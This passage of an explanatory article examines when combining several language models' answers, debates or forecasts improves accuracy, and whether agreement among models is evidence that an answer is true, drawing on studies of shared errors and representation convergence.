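| One answer from each of six models, combined | 59.1% |
| Six answers from WizardLM-2, combined | 65.7% |

Combining six answers from the best model worked better than combining answers from six different models. The other five models had win rates of 25.4% to 43.9% on their own, and including them lowered the average quality of the answers that the aggregator received. The mixture still beat the best model alone, so comparing only those two would have suggested that mixing models helps.

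A calculation with two models shows how much weaker the second one can be before it does harm. Suppose the first model's typical error is 1, the second's is s, and the errors have correlation r. The mean squared error of their average is

(1 + s² + 2rs) / 4

Averaging two models' answers gives a lower mean squared error than the first model alone only if s is less than √(3 + r²) − r, where s is the second model's typical error divided by the first's and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second model's typical error can be up to 73% larger than the first's. This limit falls to 23% at a correlation of 0.6 and 5% at 0.9, so the more alike the two models' errors are, the closer the second must be to the first in accuracy for averaging to help.

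Li and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the mix of three small models and the sampling temperature. Higher average accuracy and more varied answers both improved the result, but accuracy mattered more. On a mathematics test, raising average accuracy by one standard deviation added 4.7 points, while raising variety by the same amount added 2.8. However, the three models differed a lot in skill. One scored 69.6% on mathematics, and the others scored about 54%. Variety might matter more than accuracy in a group of equally good models.

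Li and colleagues also tested two models of almost equal accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B (66.4%) and Qwen2 7B (66.2%), on a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test. Combining six answers from Llama gave 71.3%, six from Qwen gave 69.0%, and three from each gave 70.7%. They count this as another case where using a single model works better. But someone who saw only the individual scores couldn't have known to choose Llama, and picking one of the two at random would give 70.1% on average, slightly less than the mixture.

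A related test combined 30 answers from Qwen and then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model that was about 5% less accurate than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%.

Mixing models also helps slightly when nobody knows which model suits a question. On questions split evenly among general knowledge, programming and mathematics, the best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeated answers from the best all-round model. Sending each question to the best model for its subject scored 62.7%, so a user who can tell the subjects apart would gain more that way than by mixing all the models.

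These were small or older models, and the results from 2026 are mixed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used models from other families to choose among several answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. This beat self-consistency, which takes the answer that a single model gives most often, by 6.6 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and by 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the gain was 20 points, though that is only six of 30 problems. The method brought no clear gain on tests where DeepSeek was already close to perfect. Some of the improvement could come from some of the other models being better than DeepSeek at certain questions.

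In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions, and taking the majority label did not improve on the best single model. The majority label agreed with human experts at 0.568, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.597. The interval around the majority's score runs from 0.430 to 0.688, so the vote could be somewhat better or worse than Gemini.

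Which judges are on a panel may matter more than how many there are. The study of 32 judges tested every possible panel of five and of seven. Choosing the most accurate judges never gave the best panel. Replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones, ranked 15th to 32nd, made the panel more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. But the researchers chose and scored these panels on the same 1,000 questions, and the smallest gain was only one question, so luck may explain some of the improvement.

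### Debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over more than one round. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods in which all the participants were copies of one model. Across four models and nine benchmarks, no method clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of its 36 comparisons. The debates corrected many wrong answers, but some methods also replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

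The researchers then mixed two models by randomly assigning each turn of the debate to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. For the four methods they tested this way, the mixed debates scored 2.7% to 8.2% higher than the average of the two same-model debates. But beating this average is a weak test, because a user could just choose the better model. *PACE* (2026) points out that one of the four mixed debates did worse than the better model debating itself. The other three did better, by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

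*PACE* also notes that the mixed-model results include no comparison with self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues report self-consistency results for GPT-4o-mini in another table, so the figures can be compared. The next table uses the simplest debate method and averages the figures over the seven benchmarks that allow voting. It leaves out the two programming tests, where many different programs can be correct.

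| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step-by-step answer | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated answers and a vote | 80.4% |
| Debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini | 77.7% |
| Debate among copies of Llama 3.1 70B | 74.9% |
| Mixed debate | 80.0% |

Mixing models improved the debate, but a vote among GPT-4o-mini's own answers did about as well. These figures don't include a vote between GPT-4o-mini and Llama without debate, so they don't show whether debating added anything beyond combining the two models.

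*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that debates between copies of the same model often do no better than a vote that uses the same amount of computing. One possible explanation it cites is that each round of debate is as likely to lower the share of right answers as to raise it, so on average the share ends where it started.

Other results on mixed debates vary. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed debates only occasionally did better than the best same-model debate. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a study in which discussion improved accuracy in mixed groups but not in same-model groups, though the study didn't measure whether the mixed models' errors were more varied. For questions with short answers, a vote is still the better default, because it is simpler and debate hasn't reliably beaten it.

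### Averaging forecasts

Averaging works well for probability forecasts, and its effect on accuracy can be calculated exactly. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p̄ be the average of n forecasts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Each forecast's error can be split into two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the forecasts removes the cross term, because the differences from the average add up to zero. This leaves

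(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. If three models give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097. The variance is 0.007, so the squared error of the average forecast is 0.090.

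The average forecast can't have a larger squared error than its members have on average, but it can do worse than the best member, whose squared error here was 0.04. Douven (2026) warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that more spread isn't always better. Changing a forecast changes the members' average error as well as the spread. If the first model had said 0.2 instead of 0.6, the spread would be ten times as large, but the squared error of the average would roughly double to 0.188.

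In an early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger and colleagues, took the median forecast of twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions in a live tournament. The median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. This is promising, but with so few questions, the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

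Part of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes rather than from any shared flaw. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome puts both of them wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Good forecasters also err together when something unlikely happens, because they all gave it a low probability. Averaging can't remove this part of the error, whichever companies the models come from.

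Newer models can still differ enough for combining them to help. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting. All five received the same kind of background research. The researchers then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the models.

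The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The table shows how much the score fell when the best team was chosen without a given model. On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
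| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini come from different companies, yet their forecasts were so similar that either model could replace the other. Combining their forecasts added at most 0.6 points to the better model's score.

Researchers at the forecasting company Mantic say that the best team of five forecasts never used only one model. But their rules allowed at most three forecasts from each model, so no team could have. They also chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and give no margins of error. Mixing also did better in their separate tests of three-model mixtures, which didn't have that limit, so the general result is more believable than the exact figures.

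Averaging can't make poor forecasts good. Douven asked 15 models about 94 events that were decided after all the models had finished training, and told them not to search the internet. The plain average had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula that combined the forecasts using a weight for each model, learned from 160 older questions, reached 0.241.

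The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the others' (a correlation of 0.48) and were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy. Douven concludes that the formula benefits from differences between the models. But with only 15 models, this correlation could be due to chance.

The formula may also have done better partly because it avoided extreme forecasts. Douven found a simpler formula, based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's forecasts, that did almost as well (0.243). The simpler formula can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, so much of its advantage over the plain average probably comes from making fewer confident mistakes.

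Live tournaments avoid the problem of models having already seen the outcomes. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots compete against a team of ten expert human forecasters. The bots are automated forecasters that usually combine one or more models with news searches. A score of 0 means the bots and experts did equally well, and a negative score means the experts did better.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which the best bot scored −4.51 on its own. Teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. The summer tournament had a similar pattern. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from the experts, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

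These results favour a small team of good forecasters over a large team of mixed quality. They don't show how much it helps to combine models from different companies, because many bots use the same companies' models and some already combine several. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament came 11th. It includes Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate only weakly with those of other models, which is also why Aitchison and colleagues found Grok valuable.

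### When a second company's model is worth the cost

Someone who pays for a second company's model could instead spend the money on more answers from the first, or on a stronger model. Suppose two estimates from the first model have errors with a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them reduces the mean squared error by 5%. Averaging one of them with an estimate from an equally accurate second model reduces it by 20% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. But if the second model's typical error is 20% larger than the first's, the reduction is only 3%, and asking the first model again would be better.

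When two models disagree, there is no majority answer, so for questions with a definite answer a second model is most useful for finding answers to check. In the earlier example, two models are each right on 800 of 1,000 questions and often miss the same ones. They give different answers to 208 questions, and checking those would catch 128 of the first model's 200 mistakes. The other 72 would go unnoticed because both models give the same wrong answer.

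This also suggests a way to save money. *HCP-MAD* (2026) asks two different models first and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it runs a debate and, if that fails, a wider vote. Another way is to reserve the extra models for important decisions. The research system in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) has GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change to the code, but uses a single model for routine work.

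A user can fairly easily test whether a second model helps with a particular task, given a few hundred cases with known answers, preferably from after the models' training. In Douven's study, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 15 on the original set of questions, many of them decided before its training ended, but ninth on the newer ones.

The user should then compare the mixture with repeated answers from the best single model at the same total cost. If there are many possible mixtures, it is safer to choose one using half of the cases and score it on the other half, because the best of many mixtures will score well partly by luck.

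Each case should count once, however many models answered it. When Hossain and colleagues treated every judge's vote as separate evidence, 79% of their samples of 100 pairs of answers showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

Suppose that, on 300 test cases, the mixture corrects 24 of the single model's mistakes but adds 12 new ones. It then gets 12 more cases right, a gain of 4 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is about √(24 + 12) = 6 cases, so the gain is just large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the mixture corrected 15 mistakes and added 12, the result would be little reason to pay for the second model.

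For prompts with no right answer, the user can count the different ideas in the replies instead. Someone who wants fresh metaphors for time could compare ten replies from one model with five from each of two models, and see which set has more metaphors other than time as a river.

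## Whether agreement among models is evidence of truth

A person who asks three companies' assistants a factual question and gets the same answer three times will usually trust it more than a single answer. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On this question, each model is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. Once the right answer is fixed, one model's answer gives no information about another's.
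3. The models agree.
4. So their answer is very probably right.

The second premise is statistical independence, which models from separate companies mostly lack. Bayes' rule shows how much that matters:

odds that the answer is right = prior odds × P(all give it | it is right) / P(all give it | it is wrong)

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, with both equally likely beforehand, and each model is right 80% of the time. Three independent models are all right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If the three are copies of one model, the second and third answers add no information, and their shared answer is still right only 80% of the time.

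Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three repeat one shared source half the time and answer independently the other half, and that the source and each independent answer are right 80% of the time. All three are then right 65.6% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512) and all wrong 10.4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 86% of the time.

| Models that all agree | Independent | Shared source half the time | Copies |
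|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.1% | 85.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86.3% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 85.7% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 81.9% | 80% |

When models share a source, agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence of truth than agreement among three. Ten independent models would all agree only about 11% of the time, so ten that do agree are probably repeating the source, and their answer is about as reliable as the source.

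The prior probability matters too. If a claim had only a 10% chance of being true before the models answered, agreement among three independent models would raise that to 88%. With the half-shared source, agreement would raise it to only 41%, so the claim would still probably be false.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes agreement more informative because models making unrelated mistakes would often choose different wrong answers. The two models in the earlier example, which often miss the same four-option questions, give the same right answer 720 times and the same wrong answer 72 times. Their shared answers are right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for either model alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, their shared answers would be right 98% of the time.

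### Questions with a popular wrong answer

The first premise can fail even for a model that is usually right. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. If three voters each have only a 20% chance of getting this right and answer independently, an answer they all give is right just 1.5% of the time, so independence makes their agreement more misleading.

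Language models can also do worse than chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave five open-weight models 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, while random guessing would average 50%. The scores were this low partly because the test's makers had kept questions that leading models failed. On 100 factual questions of a more ordinary kind, the same models were right 61% to 80% of the time. Across four sets of questions, pooling 125 answers from the five models gave no consistent improvement over a single answer.

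One method can find the right answer from a human crowd even when the majority is wrong. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will say yes. In the Philadelphia example, 80% say yes, but the average prediction is 92%, because people who don't know the answer expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The method picks "no" because it gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%. This requires a minority who know the answer and also know that most people don't. The method brought no consistent gain with language models, which were better at predicting what other models would say than at answering correctly.

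### Confident errors shared by GPT and Claude

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement is a sign of correctness. The main part of the study covers only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which students on a graduate course asked each question 50 times. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

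Ding then compared GPT-4.1's most frequent answers with those of three Claude models on 46 of the questions.

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both missed | Same wrong answer | Expected from letter preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

Luck probably doesn't explain the results for Haiku and Sonnet, but it could for Opus. The models also made these shared mistakes consistently. On average, GPT-4.1 gave its wrong answer in about 85% of tries and Claude in about 78%, so asking either one again would usually not have revealed the problem.

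The figures also put bounds on how often shared answers were right. Each Claude model agreed with GPT-4.1 on between 22 and 29 questions. For Sonnet, 10 of the shared answers were wrong, so at most 19 of 29 (66%) were right. Sonnet alone was right about 63% of the time, so agreement from GPT-4.1 was almost no extra evidence that an answer was right. For Opus, only six shared answers were wrong, so 73% to 79% were right, compared with 58% for Opus alone. The samples are tiny, and a handful of different answers could reverse the contrast between Sonnet and Opus. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and GPT-4.1 is well out of date.

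A larger test on legal questions also counts against trusting the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, so the best model was right more often when the two disagreed. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first one's answer and measures how unexpected each of its n tokens is. One of its two measures is perplexity:

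exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens))

The perplexity is 2 if the second model gives every token in the first model's answer a 50% chance, and 20 if it gives every token a 5% chance. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, high perplexity identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Even if two models share many mistakes, they can differ on enough others for the comparison to be useful.

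### When the models are right and the answer key is wrong

The official answer to one of the 46 questions in Ding's comparison is B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. The models could have made the same mistake, or the answer key could be wrong.

Models can agree on wrong answers as well as right ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model was wrong on the same 160 questions, each of which had ten options. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied fairly evenly across the questions from 23% to 100%, so the models often converged on one wrong option but seldom unanimously.

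On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. For six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Nearly all models choose the right answer to an easy question, but usually some of them avoid a wrong option even when it is tempting. It was therefore good evidence that the key was at fault when nearly all the models chose the same answer against it.

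Seven questions is a small sample, and Bradley notes that most of the official answers are correct and unique. The models' agreement helped find questions to recheck, but someone still had to look up the facts. An editor who changed the answer key to match the models would have introduced an error on the seventh question.

### The case that models converge on reality

Models may also agree because they have all learned about the same world. Two thermometers in one room agree because both respond to the temperature, which is no reason to distrust them. The second premise allows for this, since it requires only that the models' answers be independent given the truth.

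A neural network turns each picture or sentence into lists of numbers, called representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations of networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of an ideal reality.

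The researchers tested this with 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each item, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items were on both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two models' lists of neighbours for item i, k is 10 and n is 1,024. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, up to a score of about 0.16. At that score, two models share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match or a poor one.

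They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also show mathematically that, in an idealised world, one kind of training makes the similarity of two events a and b depend on

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

One measure of the similarity between two events is how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If photographs and sentences both recorded every event in full, a model trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a lot out, but one language model trained only on text still arranged colours much as people perceive them.

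### What the later tests found

Later researchers mostly confirmed that models agree about which items are related, but disagree about how far this agreement goes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on some similarity measures even when pictures and captions are paired at random. When they used random pairings to correct for this, the correlation with language skill fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours.

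*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also increasingly agree on the links that connect the whole collection, but much less on the distances between items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that this measure of links mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result. It also shows that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend by itself, so it is still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges.

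In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. Both results fit the view that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

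Koepke and colleagues also found that the link with language skill weakens for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the link depends on the captions. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, but only 0.26 with short synthetic ones, which was not clearly different from zero.

Language models resemble each other internally much more than they resemble vision models. On the Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.5 between two language models, compared with at most 0.143 between one of them and a vision model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates one text model's embeddings into another's without any matching pairs. But language models share much of their training text, so their similarity is weaker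 evidence of convergence on reality than the smaller overlap between language and vision models.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models' representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. A language model's observations come partly from people who repeat mistakes, so models could agree on something false.

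### Why similar representations don't imply correct answers

A model can know which things are related without knowing which statements about them are true. Two models could both place Philadelphia and Harrisburg close to Pennsylvania and to each other, which would earn them a perfect score on the neighbour test, and still both name Philadelphia as the capital.

Models that converge on the statistics of text can also converge on its mistakes. If most pages that mention a historical event give the wrong date, a model that predicts those pages perfectly will give the wrong date too. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately. They expect false statements to become rarer only if the training data is diverse and complete enough.

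The best evidence for convergence comes from things a camera can record, so it doesn't show that models converge on the truth about contract law or the causes of a war. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When Herbst and colleagues compared language models, those that more closely matched a vision model scored higher on a test of school science (a correlation of 0.73), but not clearly higher on a test of mathematics.

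The studies of shared mistakes found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Some of this similarity comes from errors in the answer keys and from wrong options that look plausible. But if models were becoming more alike only because they were getting closer to the truth, their remaining mistakes would stay varied, so truth is probably not the only cause of their agreement.

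### When there is no right answer

Models can agree even when a question has no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from four companies write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, such as an invented law of physics, and mark one of the four options as correct. Other models, which couldn't see the mark, chose the same option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This rose to 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

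Part of the explanation is that models write tests in similar ways. For most models, the option marked correct was the longest of the four in more than half of the questions that followed a paragraph. But length alone couldn't explain the models' 86% score, and when the researchers tried to guess the answers themselves, they did much worse than the models.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 32 random characters instead of a question and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than their general letter preferences would explain, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models may have reacted to the same features of the string, such as a letter that appeared in it.

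Open-ended prompts have no right answer, so agreement on them can only show a shared taste or a shared source. If ten models compare time to a river, that doesn't make the river a good metaphor. Agreement among models also isn't reliable evidence of what people would say, since the most common answers from models and students usually differed in the one-word census.

Many real prompts mix facts with judgment. In the Duke University experiment, models usually answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. A tenant who gets this answer from three assistants might assume it is the law. Whether 24 hours is reasonable is a matter of opinion, but the legal minimum where the tenant lives is a fact the tenant can look up.

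### Checks that separate truth from artifact

A source outside the models usually adds far more evidence than another model does. In the example with a half-shared source, an answer that three models agree on is right 86.3% of the time. If a fourth model of the same kind agrees, the figure falls to 85.7%. If an independent source that is also right 80% of the time agrees instead, it rises to 96%. That source could be the statute for a legal question or a test run for a program. A web page written by a chatbot isn't independent, and neither is the page from which the models learned the claim.

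Rewording a question and reordering its options can reveal when models agree because of the question's format. Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample was small. The model preferred the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions. Bradley gave GPT-4o only the list of possible answers, without the question, and it still strongly preferred some of them. If several models choose the same option without seeing the question, their agreement on that option when they do see the question is weak evidence that it is correct. An answer that stays the same in these tests can still be false, because a model that has wrongly learned that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will say so however the question is worded.

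Agreement is stronger evidence when the models learned from different material. A model trained only on text from before a rumour began can't have learned the rumour, but it also can't confirm recent events. Such differences are hard to find among current chat models because so many train on the same web archive. Bradley suggests choosing a model whose mistakes are unusual, and found that one version of Llama 3 stood out from the other 36 models. Closely related versions of Llama didn't stand out, so its independence probably didn't come from different pretraining data.

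A user can also test a group of models on questions whose popular answer is known to be false. Suppose a law firm has 50 ordinary questions and 50 that people often get wrong. The models agree on 40 of the ordinary questions, and 38 of those shared answers (95%) are right. They agree on 30 of the other questions, but only 12 of those shared answers (40%) are right. Combining the two sets would give 71% and hide this difference.

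Famous misconceptions make poor test questions because many web pages correct them, and a model may have learned the correction. The firm would learn more by asking about mistakes its own staff have had to correct, such as a deadline that clients often get wrong.
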